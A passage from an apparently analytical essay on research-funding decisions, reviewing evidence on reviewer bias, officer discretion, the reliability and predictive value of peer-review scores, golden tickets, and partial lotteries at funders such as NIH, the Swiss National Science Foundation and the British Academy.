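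These numbers come from a 2013 draft. The abstract of the published version, Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3%. A funder could accept a loss that small if it had another good reason to exclude them. Li suggests that students from minorities or rural institutions may look at a clubby field and never enter it, and a study of applications cannot count them.

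Li measured closeness by citations, and a reviewer may cite someone she has never met. Her result therefore supports using expert reviewers, and only indirectly supports conversation between funders and applicants. In a study of China's national science foundation, however, Huang (2022) found that applicants with personal connections to panel members were more likely to win, although their publications were of poorer quality than those of other applicants.

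### Awards out of score order

NIH staff had some freedom to depart from the ranking even before the agency gave up funding lines. The Good Science Project, an American science-policy group, notes that federal rules make reviewers' recommendations advisory. In Li's data, though, institutes departed from score order in fewer than 4% of cases, usually because new results had strengthened an application.

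Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, studied cases where staff departed from peer-review scores in awarding an NIH fellowship for postdoctoral researchers. They compared applicants funded despite a score below the cut-off with applicants passed over despite a better score. Those passed over went on to win more research funding, even without the fellowship. Ginther and Heggeness conclude that peer review predicts good science and later independence better than staff discretion does.

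This result is partly circular, because much later research funding also depends on peer reviewers, who may like the same qualities in a scientist as the earlier reviewers did. Azoulay and Li note that the people staff promoted might have done better on other measures. The fellowship also supports beginners, while ARPA-E's directors choose technical projects in a field they know well, so staff could be good at one task and bad at the other.

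Loosening the funding line seems to have done little harm at NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. When the 2009 stimulus gave the institute more money, it funded 165 R01 grants that its usual line would have excluded. According to Wang, these grants had about the same citation impact per dollar as 458 grants above the line. This supports funding further down the ranking more than it supports letting officers pick exceptions.

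Exceptions can also favour groups that already do well. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* estimates that NIH funded about 119 applications from white investigators ranked between the 35th and 59th percentiles, where a lower percentile is better, and none from Black investigators in that range. About 1.5% of all applications had a Black lead investigator. If the share was the same within this range, even-handed choices would have produced about two awards to Black investigators on average, and none roughly one time in six. The count alone does not prove bias, but it gives a funder reason to check who benefits from its exceptions.

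A 2017 competition in Kazakhstan shows how badly discretion can go wrong. The country's science ministry received 4,488 applications and sent each to three anonymous experts, most of them from abroad. Panels of local scientists and officials, some of whom had applied for grants themselves, then voted on the awards. Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiating science funding*, found that the experts' scores explained little of who won, and that an applicant's closeness to the panels mattered most. Experts gave men and women similar scores once the researchers accounted for academic record and other factors, but the panels chose men more often, mainly in natural resource management.

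### Hiding the applicant's name

A funder that worries about connections can instead hide applicants' identities from reviewers. Villum Fonden, a Danish private foundation, does this in its Villum Experiment programme for unconventional ideas. Reviewers still have individual discretion over ideas, because each has one vote, known as a golden ticket, that can guarantee funding for a proposal.

This combination makes it hard to isolate the effect of anonymity. Wang reports that the published study of the programme relies on interviews and surveys about how grantees perceive risk. Such evidence can show whether researchers felt free to propose something unusual, but not whether reviewers would have chosen different projects if they had seen the names.

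Most of the evidence for anonymity comes from other settings. Unlike local panels, distant experts in Kazakhstan treated men and women alike, but they also judged each team's record, so the applications were not blind. At ARPA-E, scores for technical merit and impact predicted directors' choices, while scores for applicants' qualifications had little or no link with them. Officials with discretion can apparently disregard an applicant's fame even when no rule hides the applicant's name.

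When applications are anonymous, reviewers cannot use an applicant's record to judge whether the team can do the work, and in a small field they may guess who wrote the proposal anyway. Anonymity also prevents the people who decide from interviewing applicants. Staff who have no say in the choice can still advise applicants, and the funder can negotiate the plan with the winners after reviewers have chosen them.

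### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest way for a funder to guard against unequal access is to offer every applicant the same contact, for example by publishing its answers to enquiries or giving everyone one short call. But staff will probably be less frank in public, and blunt advice such as "don't bother" may be the most useful part of a private call.

Conflicts of interest need stricter rules. At ARPA-E, another director takes over the review when the usual one has a conflict, although this loses some specialist knowledge. Asking panel members to leave the room when their own applications come up may not be enough. Members did this in Kazakhstan, but the colleagues who stayed could still vote for them and hope for the same favour later. A stricter rule would bar panel members from applying at all, but that would make it harder to recruit active scientists.

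Fixed terms keep officials from building a permanent circle of favourites. They also give ARPA-E's directors little reason to choose safe projects to protect a long career at the agency. But a director needs time to design a programme and select projects, which then last 2.7 years on average, so a director who serves a single term will often leave before the projects finish. The successor has to manage work that she did not choose and may not believe in.

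Azoulay and Li advise agencies to record each departure from the usual rules and track the results. Kazakhstan's panels did not have to explain their votes, and a short written reason for every exception would have made them easier to challenge. Keeping such records takes little work, but an official who must defend each choice may go back to funding whatever scored well. To limit that, a funder could set aside a fixed number of awards for officers' choices and judge them as a group after several years, so that no single failure counts against the officer who chose it.

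## Scoring and ranking proposals

Whether staff should follow a ranking depends on how good it is. A funder wants different reviewers to produce roughly the same order, and the proposals at the top to lead to better research than those further down. It may also worry that scoring penalizes some proposals just for being unusual.

### From separate reviews to one ranking

At NIH, the assigned reviewers can revise their scores after the committee's discussion, before the agency calculates the committee's mean score. According to *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023), NIH rounds that mean to one decimal place and multiplies it by ten, so 2.34 becomes 23, then converts most R01 scores to percentiles. An application's percentile is the share of the committee's applications with an equally good or better average (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015, *Examining the Predictive Validity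 of NIH Peer Review Scores*). Using percentiles stops a lenient committee's applicants from winning more than their share of the money, but it also penalises applicants whose committee receives unusually strong proposals.

In 2007 and 2008, NIH funded at least 95% of new R01 applications that scored in the best ten percentiles and 57% of those between the 15th and 20th percentiles. Lindner and Nakamura count about 15% of the awards as made out of score order, far more than Li did.

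Ranking proposals by their mean score ignores disagreement among reviewers. On a scale where 1 is best, scores of 2, 3 and 3 have the same mean as scores of 1, 1 and 6, so a proposal that all three reviewers quite like ranks the same as one that two reviewers love and the third thinks is poor.

### Whether other reviewers would choose the same proposals

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, tested how much Australian medical grants depended on chance. Of the 2,705 proposals that 45 panels scored in 2009, 620 won funding. For each proposal, they drew scores at random from those its panel had given, so that some members' scores counted twice and others not at all. They repeated this many times and measured how far each proposal moved in the ranking.

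Of the 620 funded proposals, 59% fell below the funding line in at least one draw. Of all proposals, 9% stayed above the line in every draw and 61% never reached it. In the least consistent panel, one proposal's rank ranged from fifth to last.

The 59% includes proposals that lost in very few draws, so it doesn't mean that a new panel would have rejected more than half of the winners. But the method could understate the role of chance, because all the scores came from people who had heard the same discussion. Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ more.

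A common way to measure agreement is *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, had 412 scientists re-review 48 real R01 proposals, with about 26 reviews of each. They estimated a reliability of 0.2 with three reviewers per proposal and found that a funder would need twelve to reach 0.5. Reviewers agreed noticeably more only on the quality of the investigator, perhaps because they can count past papers and grants.

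Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found better but still modest agreement at four Norwegian funders, with single-review reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29. The formula gives these values for different numbers of reviewers:

| Reviewers per proposal | Re-reviewed NIH proposals | Norway, lowest funder | Norway, highest funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
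| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Statisticians often call a reliability of 0.75 good. The Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per proposal to reach it. In the invented programme, going from three reviewers per proposal to twelve would raise the number of reviews from 1,200 to 4,800.

Discussion does not appear to be a substitute for extra reviewers, because in two experiments it did not bring separate panels closer to agreement. A team at the University of Wisconsin ran panels in the NIH style on real applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides for NIH by Carnes and Pier (2017), reports the results on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement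 between panels was −0.05. In a Finnish experiment by Fogelholm and colleagues, which Wang summarises, two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores.

The Wisconsin team also compared 43 reviewers' individual ratings and written critiques of 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed.

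That conclusion is probably too strong for grant review as a whole. Every application in the experiment eventually won NIH funding, some only after revision, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains. The proposals Forscher and colleagues used had also all eventually won funding. Reviewers were therefore separating good proposals from very good ones, and reliability falls when proposals are alike. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes a demonstration that a sample this narrow will often show zero reliability even if reviewers agree adequately across the full range. The same effect appeared at Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders. Its reviewers' scores were the closest together of the four funders', but they were also the least reliable because its proposals differed least.

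Reviewers seem to agree more about which proposals to reject than about which to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* applied a hypothetical funding threshold and found that pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. This is a bigger problem for a funder that supports a tenth of its applicants than for one that supports half, because the more selective funder has to choose among the proposals on which reviewers agree least.

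Training reviewers may not help much. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes the Wisconsin team as finding that reviewers were internally consistent but differed in how they converted the number of weaknesses into a score. A funder could adjust scores for each reviewer's leniency or strictness, but Hesselberg and colleagues found that removing these differences entirely would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers responded to particular proposals. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than panel members did, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about, while reviewers with greater responsibility for a proposal disagreed about 6% less. Asking for more careful reviews may therefore improve consistency more than finding closer specialists,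 but neither would help much.

### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers can disagree and still, on average, prefer better research. The largest test of this is Li and Agha (2015), reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* Li and Agha followed 137,215 R01 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 and compared projects that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, accounting for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution.

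After controlling for applicants' backgrounds, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents building on the work. Without those controls, the gap in citations was about 20%. Most of the scores' predictive power therefore did not come from reviewers rewarding good CVs, at least as far as Li and Agha could measure them.

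*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) analysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because proposals with worse scores are rarely funded today. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity among these grants. Grants in the best two percentiles received more citations than the rest, but from the 3rd percentile to the 20th, scores poorly distinguished more productive grants from less productive ones. Of the grants with a perfect percentile score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

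Fang and colleagues summarised the result with the *area under the curve*. This is the chance that a randomly chosen grant from the more cited half had a better score than a randomly chosen grant from the less cited half, with ties counted as half. Perfect scoring would give 1 and a coin toss 0.5. They got 0.54.

In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, Lauer and colleagues (2015) got 0.52 for 6,873 heart and lung grants when the outcome was papers in the most cited tenth of their topic. Better-scored grants produced somewhat more of these papers, but they also had larger budgets. Lauer and colleagues found no association between a grant's score and its number of top papers per million dollars.

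These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fang and colleagues estimate that a grant receives 9.6 fewer citations for each percentile point its score worsens, so grants at the 5th percentile receive 96 more citations on average than grants at the 15th. That is a third of the 291 citations an average grant received in Li and Agha's full sample, but only a sixth of the standard deviation of 574. An agency that makes thousands of awards can therefore gain from following the scores, though a committee learns very little from them when choosing between two proposals near the funding line.

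A more serious problem with all three studies is that they include only funded grants. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs peer review, argue that such data cannot be used to test whether scores predict success. In their example of a screening test for trainee pilots, scores had a correlation of 0.64 with finishing the training across all candidates, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores. Someone who saw only those top candidates would have thought a good screening test was nearly useless. Funded NIH grants have a similarly narrow range of scores, with 97% of those in Lindner and Nakamura's data at the 30th percentile or better.

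NIH staff also chose the worse-scoring winners by hand and negotiated changes to their plans, so some of these projects may have improved after they were scored. This could explain why Li and Agha found that, among the roughly 1% of grants funded with scores beyond the 50th percentile, those with worse scores had more citations.

The objection supports using peer review to screen out weak proposals. It gives less support for fine distinctions near the funding cutoff, because the 8th and 15th percentiles both fall within the narrow range where scores predict poorly. Researchers need outcomes for rejected work to know what reviewers miss among the proposals they reject.

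### How scoring treats unusual proposals

An unusual proposal can lose because all the reviewers mark it down, or because they disagree about it and one very low score keeps it from being funded.

Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) tested for the general kind of penalty in a grant competition at a research university. They assigned reviewers to proposals at random, which matters because a funder that matches reviewers by expertise may also send them different kinds of proposal. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and, as Carson and colleagues note, to proposals close to their own field. Specialists may see more problems in proposals they understand well. Wang cites the study for the opposite finding, a penalty on work far from the reviewer's field.

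This seems to conflict with Li's finding that NIH applicants did better when influential committee members were close to their work. But Li counted reviewers as close if they had cited the applicant, while Boudreau and colleagues measured overlap in subject. A reviewer may be hard on proposals in her specialty and still favour people whose work she uses. If specialists are harsher, an applicant's rank depends partly on how many of them happen to review the proposal. The penalty on novelty is harder to remove, because if most reviewers share it, adding more of them will make the ranking more consistent without making it fairer to novel work.

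Disagreement among reviewers hurts a proposal most when only the top-scoring proposals are funded. On NIH's nine-point scale, where 1 is the best score, a proposal that most reviewers score at 2 can gain only one point from an enthusiast but lose seven to a critic. Carson and colleagues cite a study by Jerrim and de Vries (2020) in which a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%, even when the other reviews were very good.

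Disagreement among reviewers probably hurts risky proposals more than novel ones. Wang cites an experiment in which 605 experienced reviewers scored mock review statements, and their scores varied more for statements describing higher risk. But in a study of 49 journals, reviewers disagreed about as much over novel papers as over others.

Carson and colleagues asked whether scientists would want a funder to count reviewers' disagreement in a proposal's favour. They recruited 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants and showed them real project titles, with abstracts available on request, alongside the mean and spread of 30 invented review scores for each project. Participants repeatedly ranked four projects in the order they would fund them. Because the scores were unrelated to the projects, the experiment could separate participants' preference for disagreement from their interest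 in particular research.

The mean score mattered most to participants, but they also preferred projects that divided reviewers. They would accept a mean 0.1 points worse for an increase of 1 in the variance. For example, on a scale reversed so that 9 is best, a project with a mean of 6.3 and a variance of 9.5 would rank above one with a mean of 6.5 and a variance of 2.3. The preference was stronger among scientists whose own research was close to the project and almost absent among those furthest from it. Participants did not show this preference when the panel was split into two opposed camps.

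In a second experiment, 250 other scientists chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one. They tended to drop a project with more disagreement. When they could add a fifth project instead, they showed no preference for projects with more disagreement. Tighter budgets could therefore push funders towards safer choices, and looser budgets might not reverse that shift.

When Carson and colleagues applied this preference to four sets of review scores, it changed only about 5% of funding decisions, or 10% when they used the preferences of scientists close to the topic. Fewer than one in ten of the researchers they contacted took part, and people who answer such a survey may be unusually critical of NIH. More importantly, the experiment measured what scientists would like to fund, and nobody carried out the projects, so we don't know whether the contested ones would have done better.

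*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) found no such link among 227 funded biomedical applications. But the full pool was 2,063 applications, and a proposal with one enthusiast and several doubters would probably have been among the 1,836 that were not funded.

Li and Agha's results give some reason to doubt that panels reject the best ideas. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%, a larger drop than for citations overall. If panels avoided work with very high potential, this drop should have been smaller. But the study covered only funded projects, and a project that became highly cited may not have looked strange to reviewers.

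### Letting one reviewer overrule the panel

Villum Fonden's golden tickets, introduced in 2017, let one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The US National Science Foundation proposed trials of them in its 2027 budget request. Panels would often have a chance to use them. In one Swiss competition, according to Wang, 22% of unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding boundary.

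Supporters of golden tickets believe that a lone enthusiast may know something that is lost in the average score. ARPA-E's directors seem to agree, since they favoured proposals with at least one very high score. But single reviews are unreliable. If only a fifth of the variation in individual scores reflects the proposals, an unusually high score is more likely to come from a generous reading than from insight, and averaging is meant to cancel that kind of error.

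Wang tested the idea on papers submitted between 2017 and 2024 to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Rejected papers often appear elsewhere later, so their citations can show what the reviewers missed. Wang examined 10,625 rejections to see which ones the conference should have accepted if it had had room for 10% more papers.

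Wang measured lone support as the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for the panel mean and the number of reviewers. The outcome was each paper's citation percentile after two years among submissions from the same year. The table compares each selection rule with a lottery among the rejected papers.

| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Citation percentile points above a lottery | 95% interval |
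|---|---|---|
| Best panel mean | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Ranking by panel mean beat ranking by lone support by 7.75 points, with an interval from 4.35 to 11.09. Lone support did about as well as chance. The highest single score appears to be a good guide in the table mainly because papers with a very high score also tend to have a good mean, and its advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the mean. In another check, 698 pairs of papers had the same mean and the same number of reviewers, but only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above the acceptance threshold. Later citations were almost identical for papers with and without such a reviewer.

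These results also help with the dispute over NIH scores, because they show that a panel's mean score has some predictive value below the cutoff, where the grant studies have almost no data. They are the best evidence so far against the reasoning behind golden tickets, but they concern conference papers, which report finished work. Grant reviewers have to judge whether a plan will succeed, and a specialist might know that a method others consider hopeless has started to work in her own laboratory. That knowledge would be much less useful for judging finished work.

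The reviewers at the conference also had no tickets. A reviewer who can save only one proposal a year would presumably choose it with care, and might act on doubts or hopes that the scores don't reflect. A large gap between two scores is a crude substitute for that choice, especially as Wang could not track reviewers across papers to see who gave everyone high scores.

Average citation percentiles also give little weight to the few exceptional successes that funders of risky research hope for. Suppose a ticket scheme funds 20 projects, of which 19 end up at the 40th percentile and one becomes the most cited work of its year. Their average is the 43rd percentile. Twenty projects at the 50th percentile would score higher, even if the one success mattered more than all the others together. Two years is also a short time for unusual work to gain recognition. In addition, Wang could find no citation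 record for about 30% of the rejected papers.

For now, the evidence favors using money for a few extra awards to fund the next proposals in the ranking, rather than giving reviewers tickets. Villum Fonden could test tickets more directly, because it knows which proposals reviewers used them to fund and can follow those projects. But even the earliest are less than ten years old, so the rare success that would justify the scheme may not be visible yet.

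## Using a lottery for part of the decision

A funder that doubts the ranking of proposals near its funding line can choose among them at random. In a *partial lottery*, reviewers screen the proposals and the funder then draws some or all of the winners at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual health research. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argued that panels cannot reliably rank the best proposals, and that reviewers' biases matter more when few proposals win. Funders in Germany, Switzerland, Austria and Britain have since tried versions of the partial lottery.

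### Where to put the draw

In the simplest design, reviewers judge each proposal against a minimum standard, and the funder rejects those that fail and draws the winners at random from the rest. If 240 of the invented programme's 400 applications pass, each has a one in six chance of getting one of the 40 awards.

A funder can instead fund the strongest proposals outright, reject the clearly weaker ones and hold a draw only among those near the funding line, whose ranking is uncertain. If the programme funds 20 proposals outright and puts 60 into a draw for the other 20 awards, each of the 60 has a one in three chance.

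The lottery can also come before review. Researchers submit short entries, the funder randomly selects which ones can become full proposals, and a panel then picks the best of those. Suppose the programme draws 100 of 400 entries and funds 40. The table shows what would happen to a proposal under each design, depending on where the panel would have ranked it among all 400.

| Panel's rank | Strict ranking | Draw above a threshold | Draw in a band | Draw before review |
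|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Certain | 1 in 6 | Certain | 1 in 4 |
| 50th | None | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 4 |
| 200th | None | 1 in 6 | None | Under 1 in 100 |
| 300th | None | None | None | Almost none |

Of the panel's 40 favourite proposals, the threshold draw would fund about seven on average, the draw before review ten, and the band about 27. The draw before review saves the most work. If a short entry takes a day and a full proposal four weeks, this draw cuts applicants' total work from 1,600 researcher-weeks to 480.

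### How the Swiss funder finds its band

The Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public research funder, uses statistics to decide which proposals are too close to separate. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, model the score that assessor j gives to proposal i as

y_ij = ȳ + θ_i + λ_ij + error,

where ȳ is the average of all scores, θ_i is how far the proposal's true quality lies above or below that average, and λ_ij reflects how strict or generous the assessor is. The method is Bayesian, which means that it starts with loose assumptions about these quantities and updates them with the scores. It produces a range of plausible values for each proposal's quality, and a high score from a generous assessor counts for less.

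The foundation can then calculate each proposal's *expected rank*:

ER_i = 1 + the sum, over all rivals k, of Pr(θ_k ≥ θ_i).

For example, a proposal with a 40% chance of being worse than one rival and a 10% chance of being worse than the other has an expected rank of 1.5. The foundation orders the proposals by expected rank and places a provisional funding line at the last one it can afford. Each proposal also gets an interval that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank. The foundation funds proposals whose whole interval is better than the line, rejects those whose whole interval is worse, and holds a lottery among those whose interval crosses the line.

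Heyard and colleagues tried this on scores from a 2020 call for postdoctoral fellowships. The medical panel had discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. Under the method, five would have been funded, five rejected, and four entered in a lottery for the last two places. In the humanities, social sciences and biology, there was a clear gap at the funding line, so no lottery was needed.

Heyard and colleagues call the band's 50% interval a political choice, made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial. A 95% interval would send more proposals into the draw. Panels have also been reluctant to leave decisions to chance. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that Swiss panels used random selection for only 8 of 134 applications, although members' reservations eased over time.

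### Choosing the odds

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, point out a problem with the Swiss reasoning. If a funder believes its model's probabilities, it can always do at least as well without a draw, by funding the proposals with the best expected results. They argue that a draw helps when the funder cannot put probabilities on the possible outcomes, for example when it knows only that a proposal's quality lies somewhere between its lowest and highest scores.

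Their method, MERIT, accepts any order of proposals that the ranges allow. If two ranges overlap, either proposal might be better. MERIT then looks for the odds that protect the funder against the worst possible order. With k awards, it chooses each proposal's chance of winning, p_i, to solve

max over p, min over possible orders, of the sum of p_i for the k truly best proposals.

When two proposals with overlapping ranges compete for a single award, a funder that always picks the first has no chance of funding the better one if that happens to be the second. A coin toss gives the funder a 50% chance of picking the better proposal, whichever it is.

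MERIT also guarantees *ex post validity*, which means that if proposal A's whole range lies above proposal B's, the funder never funds B while rejecting A. A threshold lottery can break this rule because A and B enter the draw with equal chances. In the invented programme, about one draw in seven would fund the weakest of the 240 proposals and reject the strongest. That result would be hard to explain to the losing applicant. MERIT prevents it by moving probability from B to A until A is certain to win or B is certain to lose. If A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.5, they end at 1 and 0.1.

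Under this method, as under the Swiss rule and the threshold draw, a larger budget can reduce a proposal's chances. Suppose there are four proposals and one award, and only proposals 1 and 2 might be the best, so a coin toss decides between them. With two awards, proposal 1 may be certain to belong in the top two, while 2, 3 and 4 are all candidates for the other place. Proposal 2 is then in a three-way draw, and its chance falls from one half to one third.

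Draws with fixed groups can also be very sensitive to single scores, although a lottery is supposed to make small differences matter less. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, give an example with eight proposals and two awards. The best proposal wins outright, and the next two enter a draw for the second award with equal chances. If a reviewer raises the fourth-best proposal's score by one point, it joins the draw. Its chance rises from zero to one third, and the other two drop from one half to one third. In real reviews from the Swiss foundation and two machine-learning conferences, changing one review by one point could move an applicant's chance by more than 0.3.

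Their remedy is to let the odds rise steadily with the score:

p_i = w·u_i + b, but never below 0 or above 1.

Here u_i is the proposal's score, and b is set so that the chances add up to the number of awards. The funder chooses the slope w. A steep slope comes close to strict ranking, while a flat one comes close to a draw among all proposals. Suppose four proposals score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and compete for two awards. With w = 2, b is −0.6, and the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The chances change gradually as scores change. If the second proposal's score rises from 0.4 to 0.5, b becomes −0.7, and the second and third proposals' chances move to 0.3 and 0.7.

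MERIT uses only the order of the ranges, so a funder that distrusts its reviewers' scale has more reason to use it. The smooth rule treats differences between scores as meaningful, but a funder worried about the influence of a single reviewer has more reason to choose it. The smooth rule guarantees ex post validity only if the funder adds that as a separate constraint. The evidence for both methods consists of proofs and simulations with review data, which cannot show how applicants or reviewers would respond to them.

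### Who applies and who wins

A lottery can change who wins by changing how proposals are selected or who applies. The clearest example is the British Academy, a funder of the humanities and social sciences, which switched its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000, to a threshold draw in 2022. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (British Academy, 2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100, and that around 60% passed the threshold. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards, a success rate of 19%. If 60% passed again, a proposal in the draw had roughly a one in three chance. The Academy wanted to reduce the burden on assessors. They no longer have to rank the good proposals, but they now have nearly twice as many applications to check.

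Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …*, used data on two of the Academy's fellowships to separate the effect of the lottery from other trends. They estimated that the lottery attracted about 500 additional applicants a year. The latest raw counts, added up over the scheme's two rounds a year, suggest an increase about twice as large. The estimate may be lower because it averages in the trial's smaller early rounds, or because some of the growth had other causes.

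The rise was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian researchers. Before the lottery, they submitted 13% of applications and won 11% of awards. Afterwards, they submitted 19% and won 17%. If their success relative to the average applicant had not changed, they would have won about 16% of awards with 19% of applications. So about five of the six percentage points they gained came from self-selection, and about one from a change in selection. The reason more of them applied is not clear from these figures. They may have expected fairer treatment, or publicity about the draw may have reached people who had never considered the scheme.

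Selection seems to have mattered more at the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder whose Experiment! programme paid up to €120,000 for risky ideas. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* describes the procedure used from 2017. Staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications a round, and a jury chose the best 15 to 20. The foundation then put all the eligible applications into a drum, including the jury's choices, and drew the same number again. Women won one in six grants before 2017 and one in four afterwards, which matched their share of applicants. Knoke attributes the change to the draw helping early-career researchers, a group that includes more women than the professors do. More women also applied in the last rounds, so self-selection may have contributed.

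A German foundation for innovation in university teaching held a lottery before peer review in its Freiraum scheme. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) report that the foundation received 6,033 entries of up to 1,500 characters in 2024, drew 500 at random, received 461 full proposals and funded 152. They estimate that the competition cost €4.2 million in working time, 68% less than if applicants had written full proposals straight away. The comparison relies on a survey that asked applicants whether they would have done so, and only 16% of those invited responded. If respondents overstated their willingness, the saving was smaller.

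Women submitted 41% of Freiraum applications in 2022 and 45% in 2024, and their share of awards rose from 38% to 47%. Other changes to the scheme make this weaker evidence for the lottery. In 2022 the scheme used fewer reviewers and accepted proposals in order of arrival until it had 600, which probably hurt anyone who could not write one quickly. A fair draw gives men and women the same odds, so it could have raised women's share of awards only by changing who entered. Any further gain must have come from the later review or from chance.

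### Whether chance protects unconventional work

The philosopher Shahar Avin argues that funding some research at random lets scientists explore ideas that reviewers would not choose. His paper *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* simulates scientists on an *epistemic landscape*, a map where each point is a research approach and its height is the value of what scientists would learn there. Scientists have to divide their effort between climbing known hills and looking for new ones. Reviewers favour approaches that already look valuable, while a lottery sends some scientists elsewhere. On large landscapes, funding with a random element did significantly better than peer review. Random exploration has less to offer on a small landscape because there is less left to find.

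A model like this can show that chance might help, but not how much of a real field is unexplored. In *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, Avin (2018) acknowledges that the models are fairly abstract, and he does not conclude that funders should abandon review. According to *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding*, a philosophy paper that discusses his work, the most productive system in his simulations combines peer review with a lottery.

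An obvious objection to that combination is that reviewers can remove unconventional work before the draw begins. Suppose the reviewers who set the threshold in the invented programme share the panel's tastes and pass 45% of the 160 bold applications but 70% of the 240 safe ones. Then 72 bold and 168 safe proposals enter the draw, and the bold ones win 12 of the 40 awards on average, the same number as under strict ranking. If reviewers had passed both groups at the same rate, bold projects would have won 16 on average. Limiting the draw to a band near the funding line protects unconventional work even less, because a proposal has to score quite well to get into the band.

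The objection seems to matter in practice. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) counts 394 applications for New Zealand's Explorer Grants from 2013 to 2019. Panels rejected 308 and another 30 lost in the draw, so panels made more than 90% of the rejections.

The best answer is to change what reviewers screen for. In New Zealand, three panel members read an anonymous six-page application and vote on whether it is "potentially transformative" and viable. It needs two yes votes to enter the lottery. A solid next step in an established line of work should fail this test, though it would do well in an ordinary competition. But two reviewers still have to see promise in an odd idea, and a threshold low enough to admit every such idea would also admit many bad ones.

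Austria's 1000 Ideas programme provides some evidence on how a lottery changes the mix of funded projects. The programme hides applicants' names, has a jury select the fundable proposals, and draws the winners from those. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), written for the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), found that under the lottery, applicants' earlier citations were less strongly associated with winning, and signs of novelty more strongly. Because a fair draw gives everyone in it the same chance, the difference must have come from who reached the draw, or from dropping a final ranking that had worked against novel researchers.

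The programme's projects also had more varied citation results than FWF's ordinary grants, as one would expect of risky research. This cannot be attributed to the lottery alone, since the programme also offers small, short grants and tells applicants that failure is acceptable. The evaluation also found a weakness in the screening. Members of FWF's Austrian board do the first sorting, and in a small country they may recognise who wrote a proposal, so the evaluators recommended a separate pre-screening stage that hides applicants' identities. FWF plans to keep the programme and the option of a draw.

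### Legitimacy, gaming and lost information

At a 2022 Volkswagen Foundation conference, critics of lotteries said that scientific quality must decide who gets funded and that anything else risks being arbitrary. Defenders reply that luck already decides many cases near the funding cutoff, through the choice of reviewers and the course of a panel's discussion. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that many Austrian interviewees spoke of this "hidden randomness". The reply is fair for close decisions, and most of the schemes leave the other decisions to reviewers.

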